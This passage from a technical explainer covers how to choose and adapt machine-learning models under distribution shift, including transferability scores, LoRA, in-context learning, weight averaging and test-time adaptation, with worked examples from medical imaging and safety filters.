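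$P$ is the number of weights and $T$ is the number of 5-billion-token blocks of training. Because the exponent is below 1, a model ten times larger can train on only about 6.7 times as many tokens before the decline begins. The formula predicts that the decline will begin after about 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion weights and about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion.

These predictions are consistent with Springer and colleagues' results, in which the 1-billion-weight model declined and the 7-billion-weight model did not. This is only modest support for the formula, because it extrapolates far beyond the largest model it was fitted to, two of the eight sizes fit the curve poorly, and Springer and colleagues measured different abilities.

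Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when the researchers mixed all eight languages throughout training, so changing languages was not necessary for the decline. One of the three declined more slowly than it had with separate languages. The researchers looked for a cause inside the models, such as units that had become almost inactive, but no single measurement tracked the decline at every model size.

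These results give little cause for concern to a hospital that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand reports each year, since even the smallest models in the study had trained on 40 billion tokens before they declined. The risk is greater for a company that keeps training one model on large streams of new text. Like the researchers, it could regularly measure how quickly a copy of the model learns a fixed task that it never trains the original on.

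### Predicting the best base model without fine-tuning

Fine-tuning every candidate takes a lot of compute if there are dozens of them. Ranking them by transferability score takes less, because it requires only running each unmodified model on labelled cases from the new task.

One such score, for classifiers, is LEEP. Suppose a team wants to detect pneumonia and has 50 X-rays of ill lungs and 50 of healthy ones. It is considering a model that sorts ordinary photographs into "fog" and "glass". These labels have nothing to do with X-rays, but the model's outputs may still differ between ill and healthy lungs.

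1. Run the model on all the X-rays and record the probability it gives each old label. Say it gives "fog" 80% on every X-ray of an ill patient and 20% on every X-ray of a healthy one.
2. Work out how strongly each old label points to each new one. Here 80% of all the probability given to "fog" comes from ill patients, so $\hat P(\text{ill}\mid\text{fog})=0.8$. Likewise, $\hat P(\text{ill}\mid\text{glass})=0.2$.
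3. Combine these to get the probability of the right new label for each X-ray. For an ill patient, it is $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.68$. By symmetry, it is also 0.68 for a healthy one.
4. Average the logarithms of these probabilities. The LEEP score is $\log 0.68\approx-0.39$.

*Transfer Risk Map* (2025), which adapts LEEP to medical image segmentation, gives the general formula. With clearer notation for the model's output, it is

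$$\text{LEEP}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\Big(\sum_z \hat P(y_i\mid z)\,\theta(x_i)_z\Big),$$

where $\theta(x_i)_z$ is the probability that the model gives old label $z$ on case $i$, and $y_i$ is the right new label. A higher score is better. A second model that gives "fog" 60% and 40% instead of 80% and 20% would score −0.65, and one that responds identically to both groups would score −0.69. LEEP would therefore favour the first model.

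LEEP can't rank models that were pretrained without labels. LogME (You, Liu and colleagues, 2021) can, because it estimates how well a simple linear model could explain the new labels using the pretrained model's internal features. It also works for tasks where the answer is a number.

Recent tests of these scores are mostly discouraging. Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025), in *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric*, examined a set of 11 image models that researchers often use to evaluate such scores. They compared each score's ranking of the models with the actual order after fine-tuning, using a rank correlation that gives more weight to the best models. LogME did best of the six scores, averaging 0.57, while a fixed ranking based mainly on model size and identical for every task reached 0.91.

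A score that mostly identifies larger models is of little use to a team that has already chosen a model size. When Singh and colleagues removed the larger versions from each model family, no score remained reliable across the datasets. The size of the gap between two models' scores was also hard to interpret. On photographs of pets, the same gap in LogME could mean an accuracy difference of 0.5 or 2.5 percentage points.

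*Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging* (Claßen, Sourget and colleagues, 2026) compared base models that had the same architecture but different pretraining data. It tested seven transferability scores, including LEEP and LogME, on eight medical tasks. The scores' rankings generally agreed poorly with the models' actual order after fine-tuning, and they changed when the researchers drew a different sample of cases from the same dataset. The actual order also depended on whether the researchers measured accuracy or AUC. Earlier, *On dataset transferability in medical image classification* (2024) found that none of the scores it tested for ranking pretrained models correlated positively with fine-tuned performance on all its medical datasets.

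Some results are better. In *Analysis of Transferability Estimation Metrics for Surgical Phase Recognition* (2025), LogME had a rank correlation of about 0.83 on two sets of surgical videos. But another score, TransRate, tended to rank stronger models lower on the same videos. A team could use a transferability score to decide which candidates to try first, but shouldn't rely on it for the final choice.

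### A small trial

A more dependable method is to fine-tune a few candidates on the same data and with the same budget, and measure both what they gain and what they lose. Watts and colleagues point out that one fine-tuned version is not enough to characterise a base model, because the result depends heavily on settings such as the learning rate. A trial could work as follows:

1. Choose three or four base models that the team could afford to run, including an earlier checkpoint if one is available.
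2. Set aside labelled cases from the new environment for fine-tuning, for choosing settings and for the final test. Collect a second group of test cases for the earlier abilities that users still need.
3. Score every base model on both kinds of test before changing it.
4. Fine-tune each one on the same cases, for the same number of steps, at three learning rates and with two random seeds. Four base models would need 24 short runs.
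5. Score every version again. Among those that meet the requirement for the new task, compare how much each has lost on the old ones.

Suppose the new task requires 90% accuracy and two base models, P and Q, give these results, averaged over the seeds:

| | P: new task | P: old tasks | Q: new task | Q: old tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 78% | 84% | 75% | 83% |
| Low learning rate | 86% | 82% | 84% | 82% |
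| Medium learning rate | 90% | 76% | 90% | 80% |
| High learning rate | 91% | 68% | 92% | 75% |

Q is the better choice, even though P is better on both counts before fine-tuning. To reach 90% on the new task, P loses 8 points on the old ones, while Q loses only 3. A team that tried only the low learning rate would have seen both models score 82% on the old tasks and would probably have chosen P.

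The test sets must be large enough to show such differences. With 500 cases, a score near 90% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so a 1-point lead could easily be due to chance. Testing all the models on the same cases makes the comparison more precise.

If the team plans to compress the chosen model, it should do so before the final scoring. Storing weights with fewer bits changes them slightly, and some base models tolerate this better than others. Watts and colleagues compared two nearly equal models and found that the one with sharpness-aware training lost 40% less of its benchmark performance than the other when they stored the weights in 4 bits.

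A short trial can also miss damage that appears only when longer fine-tuning moves the weights further. The team should therefore compare the two best candidates again with the full dataset and training budget before choosing one.

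## Choosing what to modify: instructions, thresholds, added weights or the whole model

Before running a fine-tuning trial, a team should check whether it needs to change the weights. It may be able to meet the requirement by using the model for fewer cases, moving a threshold or rewriting the instructions. These changes take little work, are easy to undo and leave more of the earlier test results valid. For example, a hospital that stops using its pneumonia model on children can still rely on its test results for adults, whereas fine-tuning the model would require testing it on adults again.

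The table lists the main options from least to most invasive. The amounts of data are rough estimates, and every option also needs labelled cases for a final test.

| Option | Data needed | Cost | How to undo it | Shift it can repair | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow the use | Labelled cases from each group | People handle the excluded cases | Change the rule | None, but it avoids the affected cases | Excluded cases slip through |
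| Move the decision threshold | The new prevalence, or some labelled cases | Almost none | Restore the old number | Label shift, or scores that are all too high or too low | The model ranks cases badly, so no threshold works |
| Change instructions, examples or retrieved documents | A written rule, documents, or a few to several hundred examples | Longer prompts cost more on every request | Restore the old text | Concept shift that someone can describe, and missing facts | Results depend on the wording and the model |
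| Train an adapter | Tens to thousands of labelled cases | Moderate | Switch the adapter off | Covariate and concept shift | A badly chosen learning rate, or forgetting |
| Fine-tune some or all layers | Tens to thousands of labelled cases, often more for all layers | Higher, with a full copy of the weights for each environment | Reload the old weights | The same, including larger changes | Forgetting, or too few trainable weights |
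| Retrain from scratch | Thousands of cases or far more | Highest | Return to the old model | Any shift that the new data cover | Too little data, and new errors anywhere |

### Narrowing the use and moving the threshold

Narrowing a model's use works only if the system can recognise the cases it should exclude. A hospital can exclude children by date of birth, but it can't easily exclude "unusual lungs". The hospital also needs people to handle the excluded cases. If children make up 20% of 1,000 X-rays a week, radiologists have to read 200 more X-rays a week without the model's help.

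A new threshold can fix a surprisingly bad result. Suppose a new scanner makes paler images, so all the model's scores drop. Patients with pneumonia now score between 0.30 and 0.50, and healthy patients score between 0.10 and 0.25. With the old threshold of 0.60, the model misses every case, but with a threshold of 0.27 it makes no mistakes. Prior correction, the adjustment for a change in prevalence, works the same way.

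If ill and healthy patients get the same scores, no threshold can separate them. Developers can check whether a new threshold is likely to help by measuring AUC on labelled new cases, because AUC depends only on how the model ranks the cases. If AUC is as high as before but the error rate is worse, they should adjust the threshold first. If AUC has fallen, they probably need to change something other than the threshold.

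### Examples in the prompt or in the training data

A one-sentence instruction can adapt a language model to a concept shift. If a spam filter's second user wants newsletters, the instruction "newsletters are not spam" may be enough. Someone still has to know the new definition, but they can state it instead of labelling hundreds of emails.

When a rule is hard to state, developers can put examples in the prompt instead, which researchers call in-context learning. The weights stay the same, and the examples affect only the current request.

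In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave a model the same information either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. They mainly used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024. One dataset contained 3,600 descriptions of fictional celebrities. For some celebrities, the name always came before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of…". To test the model, they gave it the description and asked for the name.

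The model was almost always right when the whole dataset was in the prompt, but its accuracy was close to zero after fine-tuning on the same data. The training data also included other celebrities whose names came after their descriptions, and the fine-tuned model chose those names regardless of the question.

In-context learning also did better on logical deductions from made-up facts. Its advantage was smaller when the facts formed a larger connected body of knowledge, and almost disappeared when the model had to draw conclusions about a category from a single fact.

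Lampinen and colleagues then improved fine-tuning by having a language model write rephrasings, reversals and other consequences of the training facts, and adding these to the training data. Fine-tuning on the larger dataset worked about as well as in-context learning on the celebrity test and sometimes better on others. A company fine-tuning a model on its staff handbook could do the same, so that a sentence like "Anna Shaw runs the Leeds office" also prepares the model for the question "Who runs the Leeds office?"

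These experiments have two main limits. Most of them used nonsense words, which may have made in-context learning harder. On the largest datasets, the researchers put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, partly because longer prompts made the model less accurate.

Fine-tuning did better in a different kind of test. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) used up to 1,024 example strings to teach 18 open models artificial languages, which consist of strings of symbols that follow a hidden grammar. They then tested whether each model gave correct new strings a higher probability than slightly altered, incorrect ones. Fine-tuning was better for the language in the examples, though a few models came close with in-context learning. The two methods were equally good on other languages, and both worked only when those languages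 were similar to the one in the examples.

In-context learning also depended much more on the choice of model and the language's symbols. Ghosh and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons disagreed partly because they were unfair. Some gave the two methods different numbers of examples or models of different sizes, and others fine-tuned for only one pass through the data.

The two studies are compatible because they tested different things. It seems reasonable to put facts in the prompt if the model has to reason from them, and to consider fine-tuning if it has to learn a pattern from many similar cases. However, the models Ghosh and colleagues tested had at most 13 billion weights, and newer models may learn more from a prompt.

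Putting examples in the prompt also raises the cost of each request. A thousand examples of 100 tokens each add 100,000 tokens, so at 10,000 requests a day the model has to process a billion extra tokens daily, unless the provider can store and reuse its work on the examples. Fine-tuning costs more at the start but keeps prompts short.

### A small trained model against a large prompted one

The choice is often between fine-tuning a small model and prompting a larger one. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, compared the two for a safety filter, which decides whether a user's request to a chatbot is safe. They trained small models with about 400 million weights in eight different ways, using 29,095 labelled requests. They also prompted Ministral 3 8B, which is about twenty times larger, without training it.

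The first three rows show balanced accuracy, the average of a filter's accuracy on safe requests and its accuracy on unsafe ones. Guessing would score 50%.

| Test | Small fine-tuned models | Large prompted model |
|---|---|---|
| Requests like the training data | 78.0–84.6% | 76.8–78.9% |
| Real requests from another chatbot | 75.4–86.3% | 78.3–84.0% |
| Artificial requests, half of them disguised | 54.5–69.6% | 73.2–77.9% |
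| Harmless requests that look harmful, wrongly flagged | 27.1–66.0% | 2.0–2.6% |

A developer who tested only on requests like the training data would have chosen a fine-tuned model, which would have blocked at least a quarter of the harmless requests in the last row. Raising the threshold would reduce these false alarms, but the small models that give a score directly would still do worse than the large model, because they also ranked requests less accurately.

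The large model may have done better because of its size rather than because it wasn't fine-tuned, so this comparison doesn't show that fine-tuning caused the failures. It is still a good reason for a team to include a larger unmodified model among its candidates.

### How LoRA works

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the most common kind of adapter. A layer in a neural network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights $W$. LoRA freezes $W$ and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

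$$W'=W+s\,BA$$

If the layer has $k$ inputs and $d$ outputs, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns. Developers choose the rank $r$, usually a small number, and the scaling factor $s$. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. $B$ starts at zero, so before training the model behaves exactly like the base model.

For a layer with 1,024 inputs, 1,024 outputs and a rank of 16, the counts are:

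- Full fine-tuning trains $1{,}024\times1{,}024=1{,}048{,}576$ weights.
- LoRA trains $16\times(1{,}024+1{,}024)=32{,}768$ weights, about 3% as many.

In the small models that Alderete and colleagues used, LoRA trained 8.1 million weights in total, compared with 396 million for full fine-tuning. Training fewer weights saves memory, because the training program stores several extra numbers for each weight it changes. It also saves storage, since a company with 40 customers could keep one base model and 40 adapters in less space than two full copies of the model.

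Switching the adapter off restores the base model exactly. But while the adapter is on, the model calculates with $W'$, so it can still lose earlier abilities even though $W$ hasn't changed.

With a rank of 16, however, $BA$ can change the layer's output in at most 16 independent directions, which may be too few for a large change. Alderete and colleagues cite 2024 experiments in which Biderman and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights on code and mathematics. LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning at ranks of 16 and 64. At a rank of 256, it matched full fine-tuning when the training data were instructions with answers, but not when they were large amounts of ordinary text.

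### LoRA against full fine-tuning

The safety-filter experiments, from October 2026, were meant mainly to compare LoRA with full fine-tuning. Alderete and colleagues decided in advance to call the methods equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lay within 2 percentage points of zero. For the main test, they used an encoder, a type of model that reads a whole text at once. They trained it 15 times with each method, changing the random seed.

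At first they used conventional learning rates, 0.0002 for LoRA and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning was about 2 points better. They then tried six learning rates for each method on separate validation data and repeated the test with the best ones. LoRA's deficit disappeared:

| Learning rates | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Full minus LoRA | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
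| Conventional | 82.57% | 84.63% | +2.06 points | 1.17 to 2.95 | Inconclusive |
| Tuned | 84.45% | 84.07% | −0.37 points | −0.75 to 0.00 | Equivalent |

For both methods, the best learning rate was a quarter of the conventional one. On the validation data, LoRA scored 3.4 points lower at the conventional rate than at its best rate, while full fine-tuning scored only 0.2 points lower. A team that tries each method once, at its usual learning rate, could therefore reject LoRA because of a poor setting.

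The wording of the training answers also affected accuracy. In another part of the study, decoders, which write their answers one token at a time, learned to give a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe". When Alderete and colleagues added a one-sentence reason after each verdict in the training data, LoRA's accuracy rose by 4 points, matching full fine-tuning. An uninformative sentence of the same length didn't help. Because the reason came after the verdict, it couldn't influence the verdict when the model was in use, so it must have helped by changing what the model learned.

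The equivalence result covers one task and one small encoder. The researchers didn't tune the learning rates for the decoders, where full fine-tuning led by about 2.7 points when the training data contained only verdicts. Still, the result is a good reason to try several learning rates before choosing full fine-tuning.

### How little of the model to train

The smallest change to a model's weights is usually a new output layer, like the simple classifiers in the blood-cell and satellite studies. Its inputs are numbers that the frozen model calculates.

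In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy depends on where in the model these numbers come from. Developers usually take them from the end of the last layer. The researchers tested eight places in each layer, using 15 image models and 18 datasets. An intermediate step within the last layer gave better accuracy than the end of that layer in 64% of the 270 combinations of model and dataset. For models with about 300 million weights, the average gain ranged from 0.4 to 2.3 points, depending on the type of model.

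The best place for each dataset gave larger gains, especially on datasets that were difficult for the models. But the researchers chose it using the test results, so a developer who has to choose in advance would probably see smaller gains. Trying several places takes little compute, because the model needs to process each image only once.

A new output layer can't help if the model doesn't compute the right information. *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* (Pochinapeddi, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using a neural surrogate, a network that approximates a slow physics simulation, in this case of air flowing around a wing. The researchers trained the surrogate on 254,909 simulations of one family of wing shapes, adapted it to another family using 1,000 new simulations, and measured its average error in predicting lift.

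| What they trained | Share of weights | Error in lift |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0.495 |
| Normalisation layers and output layer | 0.05% | 0.057 |
| A new model from scratch | 100% | 0.054 |
| An adapter | 5% extra | 0.041 |
| The second half of the network (the decoder) | 35% | 0.040 |
| All weights, starting from the old model | 100% | 0.039 |

Normalisation layers rescale the numbers that pass through a network. If the new wings had changed only the scale of these numbers, adjusting the normalisation and output layers should have been enough. Adjusting them greatly reduced the error compared with no further training, but the result was slightly worse than training a new model from scratch. In four such comparisons, with different physics and different samples of wings, this method did worse than training from scratch three times and matched it once.

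The adapter did much better, achieving 83% of full fine-tuning's improvement over training from scratch. To check whether the added weights alone could explain this, the researchers attached the same adapter to a frozen network with random weights. The error was 0.112, so the adapter depended on what the old model had learned.

The old model became less useful as new data accumulated. With 1,000 new simulations, fine-tuning it was as accurate as training from scratch on about 3,250. With 10,000, fine-tuning matched training from scratch on about 1.4 times as many, and with all 36,412 the two methods had almost the same error, at 0.0262 and 0.0266. A team with that much data from the new environment should at least try training from scratch.

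The choice of data also mattered. After full fine-tuning on 1,000 simulations, the error was 0.038 when the simulations covered many flight conditions for fewer wing shapes, and 0.034 when they covered more shapes. By analogy, a hospital that can label 1,000 X-rays may do better with one from each of 1,000 patients than with ten from each of 100.

### When specialisation gains nothing

Fine-tuning on the right subject doesn't guarantee an improvement. Some of the clearest evidence comes from interatomic potentials, models that predict the forces between atoms much faster than quantum-mechanical calculations can. *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin, 2026) reviews both successes and failures.

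In one success, Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned a general potential on 40 arrangements of gold atoms. Its energy error fell from 14.8 to 4.3 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom, and it did at least as well as a new model trained on 2,000 arrangements. Deng and colleagues found that general potentials consistently underestimated energies and forces. A single correction factor, estimated from one new calculation, reduced the error by 15% on average.

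The failure concerns metal-organic frameworks, which are porous crystals of metal atoms joined by organic molecules. Researchers fine-tuned a general potential on 127 of them to produce a specialised model, MACE-MP-MOF0. *Machine Learned Potential for High-Throughput Phonon Calculations of Metal-Organic Frameworks* reported in 2024 that the model's predictions of stiffness agreed very well with experiments, even for frameworks outside the training data.

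*Evaluating Mechanical Property Prediction across Material Classes using Molecular Dynamics Simulations* (Stracke, Edwards and Evans, 2025) later compared the specialised model with five others by simulating how nine frameworks and four inorganic materials respond to pressure and heat. MACE-MP-0a, an early general model, was the most accurate overall, with an average error of 41%. According to Chepkasov and colleagues, the specialised model brought no measurable improvement on the frameworks and transferred less well to the inorganic materials. It also didn't cover calcium or tungsten, so Stracke and colleagues left two of the four inorganic materials out of the average errors.

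The specialised model's developers had started from a slightly different version, MACE-MP-0b, so this wasn't a clean before-and-after test. The result also depends on the property being predicted. In *uMOF* (2026), the specialised model was about as accurate as the best general one on stiffness, and it was the only model tested whose predicted vibrations contained no "imaginary modes", which indicate an unstable structure. Its developers had designed it for vibrations, so specialising it may have helped there without improving predictions of how materials respond to heat.

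Chepkasov and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning helps when the base model has seen too little of the new subject and the added data are informative. A team can't always know in advance whether both conditions hold, so it should compare a specialised model with the best unmodified general model on the exact quantity it needs.

### Models that adapt themselves in use

Developers apply all these methods before a model goes into use. Test-time adaptation instead keeps updating the model's weights during use, based on the unlabelled inputs it receives. This could help when conditions change faster than people can label new cases, for example when fog builds up in front of a camera.

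TENT, an influential method from 2021, does this by making the model more confident. For each batch of inputs, it calculates the entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible answers:

$$H=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$$

TENT changes the normalisation layers slightly to lower the average entropy of the model's predictions. A prediction that gives two answers for an image probabilities of 60% and 40% has an entropy of 0.67, and one that gives them 95% and 5% has an entropy of 0.20, so TENT pushes the first prediction towards the second. This improves accuracy if the model's leading answers are mostly right, but TENT uses no labels, so it can also make the model more confident in a wrong answer.

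A model can reduce its entropy to zero, the lowest possible value, by giving every image the same answer with complete certainty, which researchers call collapse. In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) deliberately caused collapse by running TENT with a high learning rate on slightly noisy photographs. After a few updates, the model put every photograph in the same class.

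They also propose an alarm that needs no labels from the new environment:

1. Set aside labelled cases from the old environment (they used 1,000) and measure the original model's error rate on them.
2. Choose an uncertainty threshold that separates its wrong answers from its right ones as well as possible. The system flags every case above this threshold.
3. After each update, run the adapted model on the same old cases and choose the threshold again. This is necessary because TENT lowers uncertainty whether or not accuracy improves.
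4. Calculate a lower limit for the error rate on the new inputs so far:

$$\text{error}_{\text{new}}\;\ge\;P_{\text{new}}(\text{flagged})-P_{\text{old}}(\text{flagged but right})$$

5. Raise the alarm if this limit is higher than the original error rate plus a tolerance, after allowing for chance in both figures.

Suppose the original model was wrong on 10% of old cases, and the system flagged another 4% that the model got right. If the system now flags 25% of new inputs, the model's error rate is at least 21% (25% minus 4%). A tolerance of 5 points above the old error rate puts the limit at 15%, so the alarm goes off once there are enough inputs.

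The alarm worked well in most of the tests. On very noisy photographs, it went off within 25 updates for every adaptation method shown. It did not go off on ordinary photographs or on satellite images where the error rate rose but remained acceptable. It also detected the deliberately induced collapse soon after the collapse began.

The formula assumes that false flags are no more common on the new inputs than on the old ones, unless enough unflagged mistakes offset them. Checking this requires labels from the new environment. The alarm can also miss mistakes the model makes with high confidence. With methods that adapt only the last layer, it failed under severe shifts until the researchers replaced uncertainty with another signal. Even when it works, it goes off later than an alarm that uses labels, and Schirmer and colleagues warn that the delay may be too long where late detection has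 serious consequences.

A team that already has 1,000 labelled old cases can also measure the adapted model's accuracy on them after each update. This check would reveal a complete collapse directly, but it could miss a problem that affects only the new inputs. Neither this check nor the alarm can detect concept shift.

### A decision procedure

A team can try the options in the following order and stop at the first one that meets the requirement on labelled cases from the new environment.

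1. Break the model's errors down by group. If they are concentrated in a group that the system can reliably recognise, and people can handle those cases, exclude it.
2. Check the ranking. If AUC is still high enough, correct for the new prevalence or choose a new threshold.
3. If the model accepts instructions, state the new rule, add the missing documents or include examples. Test a larger unmodified model with the same prompt.
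4. If the team has labelled cases for training, collect as varied a set as possible. Train a new output layer first, then an adapter, with at least three learning rates for each.
5. If the best adapter falls short, try a higher rank and then full fine-tuning, again with several learning rates. Keep the original weights, both for a quick return and because averaging them with the new ones can sometimes recover lost abilities.
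6. If there are many thousands of new cases, train a model from scratch as a comparison. Choose it if it does as well as the fine-tuned one and the old model's other abilities don't matter.
7. Consider test-time adaptation only if the appearance of the inputs changes too quickly for labelling and the right answers stay the same. Use a low learning rate, save a copy of the original weights, and have people label a small random sample regularly.
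8. Before accepting any trained model, compare it with the unmodified one and with the best available general model. Include at least one test set that differs from the training data, since the safety filters looked best on familiar requests and failed on others.

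## Fine-tuning without losing earlier abilities

A model's abilities share the same weights, so fine-tuning can raise its score on the new task while lowering its scores on almost all others.

This happened to CLIP, an OpenAI model that rates how well a caption fits a photograph. Given a caption for each category, CLIP can sort photographs into new categories without further training. In *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP*, Xia (2026) fine-tuned it to recognise breeds of cats and dogs, then tested it on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs of 100 kinds of object. The unmodified model classified 60.2% of these photographs correctly. After full fine-tuning at the learning rate that worked best for pets, it was 91.2% accurate on pets and 5.0% on CIFAR-100. With LoRA at its best learning rate, it was 91.9% accurate on pets and 51.9% on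 CIFAR-100. A team that tested only on pets would have seen almost no difference between the two versions.

LoRA can also retain old abilities by learning very little of the new task. At the lowest learning rate, it kept nearly all of CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-100 but reached only 19% on the new pets task. Comparing methods fairly, like comparing base models, therefore requires equal scores on the new task.

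### How a new output layer distorts good features

Fine-tuning can also make a model less robust on the new task itself. When developers adapt an image model to new categories, they usually give it a new output layer with random starting weights. This layer predicts the category from the image's features, which are the numbers the rest of the network calculates.

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared training only the output layer with training all the weights. They tested each model on images like the training data and on images that differed from them, such as sketches instead of photographs. These are the averages over ten such shifts:

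| What they trained | Similar images | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer only | 83% | 66% |
| All weights at once | 85% | 59% |

Fine-tuning can make a model less accurate on inputs unlike the fine-tuning data if its output layer starts out random. A random output layer gives bad answers at first, and training corrects them by changing the output layer and the features at the same time. The features change most for inputs that resemble the fine-tuning data, and the output layer adjusts to these changed features. Other inputs keep more of their old features, which the output layer does not fit.

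A small invented example, simplified from theirs, shows the effect exactly. Suppose the right answer is always $x_1+x_2$, and the model computes

$$f(x)=v\,(b_1x_1+b_2x_2).$$

Pretraining has produced perfect features, $b_1=b_2=1$, so the model only needs an output weight of $v=1$. The new output weight starts at 0, and $x_2$ is 0 in every training example.

- If all the weights train together in very small steps, $v$ and $b_1$ both change until $v\,b_1=1$, which happens at $v\approx0.79$ and $b_1\approx1.27$. The training error is then zero. But $b_2$ is still 1, because $x_2$ never affected the error. For an input with $x_1=0$ and $x_2=10$, the model answers 7.9 instead of 10.
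- If only the output weight trains, it rises to 1 and the model is right for every input. Training all the weights afterwards changes nothing, because no error remains.

Stopping the joint training early doesn't help, since $v$ approaches 0.79 from below and is never close to 1. Kumar and colleagues proved a more general version of this result for two-layer linear networks.

Their remedy is to train the output layer first and then all the weights. Real features are imperfect, so the second stage still improves them, but it changes them much less than ordinary fine-tuning does because it starts with small errors. In the experiments, the features moved 10 to 100 times less. Accuracy was about 1 point higher on similar images and 10 points higher on shifted ones, for roughly the same amount of computation.

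The problem depends on the pretrained model having good features and on the new images differing greatly from the old ones. When Kumar and colleagues used a weaker pretrained model, or new images very close to the old ones, training all the weights could do better on the new images than training only the output layer.

### Averaging the old and new weights

Developers can also recover some of what a model has lost after fine-tuning is finished. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, proposed a method called WiSE-FT, which takes a weighted average of the base model's weights $\theta_0$ and the fine-tuned weights $\theta_1$:

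$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1$$

The mixing weight $\alpha$ runs from 0 (the base model) to 1 (the fine-tuned model). Averaging produces a single model of the same size, so it takes no more compute to run. For a LoRA adapter, the average is $W+\alpha\,s\,BA$, so developers only need to multiply the adapter's scaling factor by $\alpha$.

Wortsman and colleagues tested the method mainly on CLIP. On six shifts, including satellite images from other regions and frames from videos, an equal mix was 1.7 to 23.2 points more accurate than the fine-tuned model. It was at most 0.3 points less accurate on the data used for fine-tuning.

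It's surprising that this works, because averaging the weights of two neural networks usually gives a network no better than an untrained one. Here fine-tuning started from the base model's weights, and accuracy stayed high along the straight line between the base and fine-tuned weights. Wortsman and colleagues did not fully explain why. Accuracy along the line can also drop if fine-tuning moves the weights too far. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) suggests this is why a middle value of $\alpha$ was not close to the best for its own fine-tuning method.

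Wortsman and colleagues recommend $\alpha=0.5$ when developers know nothing about the new task. A team with labelled validation cases from both environments can choose the value more carefully. Suppose a hospital has fine-tuned a pneumonia model and gets these results for six mixes:

| $\alpha$ | New hospital | Old hospital | Average, equal patient numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 92% | 83.5% |
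| 0.2 | 81% | 92% | 86.5% |
| 0.4 | 87% | 91% | 89% |
| 0.6 | 90% | 89% | 89.5% |
| 0.8 | 91% | 85% | 88% |
| 1 | 91% | 80% | 85.5% |

If the new hospital requires 90%, the team should choose $\alpha=0.6$. The model then loses 3 points at the old hospital instead of the 12 it would lose without averaging. If there is no fixed requirement and the old hospital treats three times as many patients, $\alpha=0.4$ is better, with a weighted average of $(3\times91\%+87\%)/4=90\%$.

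Trying each value requires only running the model, not training it again. But the mix that scores best of the six will look slightly better than it is, so the team should test it on cases they have not yet used.

### Where these remedies did not help

Neither remedy improved on a plain adapter in a test on visual question answering. In *LARGO*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned PaliGemma, a model with 3 billion weights that answers questions about images. They used a tenth of the training questions from a standard dataset, then tested the model on that dataset and five others, including one whose questions require outside knowledge.

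| Method | Original dataset | Average of five others |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer only | 43.7% | 24.5% |
| Plain LoRA | 64.9% | 40.8% |
| Output layer first, then fine-tuning | 64.2% | 40.4% |
| Averaged weights (WiSE-FT) | 64.3% | 40.2% |
| LARGO | 65.3% | 42.6% |

The paper proposes LARGO, a form of LoRA that learns a limit on how much each layer can change. The two older remedies scored less than a point below plain LoRA, a difference that could be chance, but they clearly didn't produce the large gains seen in the earlier image experiments.

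The low score for training only the output layer may explain part of this. Kumar and colleagues' argument assumes that the features already contain what the new task needs, and here they apparently did not. The same paper's tests on a small image model fit this explanation. Training only the output layer also did badly there, and training it first lowered accuracy on shifted images from 33.4% to 31.6% in one set of tests and raised it only from 33.7% to 34.0% in another. A team that gets a poor score from training only the output layer should therefore expect less benefit from training it first.

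Another common approach adds a penalty to the training error for moving away from the base model. Some methods penalise changes in the weights, and others penalise changes in the features or raw scores. Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, found that such methods made some versions of CLIP more robust but not others. They argue that these distances are imperfect substitutes for what matters, which is how much the model's outputs change on unfamiliar inputs. They therefore distort the training images, for example by changing the colours, and penalise the difference in outputs directly:

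$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|f_\theta(\tilde x_i)-f_0(\tilde x_i)\big|^2$$

Here $\tilde x_i$ is a distorted image, $f_0$ is the base model and $f_\theta$ is the model in training. Combining this penalty with a second one, which encourages the same answer for an image and its distorted copy, improved all four versions of CLIP tested. But the method can only preserve the model's behaviour on inputs that resemble the distorted images, and artificial distortions may be a poor imitation of images from a new scanner.

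### KL divergence and RL's Razor

For language models, the amount by which fine-tuning changes the answers can be a good guide to how much the model forgets. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a question $x$, with $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ as the probability that the base model gives answer $y$ and $\pi(y\mid x)$ as the probability after fine-tuning, it is

$$\text{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}.$$

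The divergence is the average drop, on a logarithmic scale, in the probability of the answers the base model would give. It is 0 if nothing has changed and large if fine-tuning has made the base model's usual answers rare.

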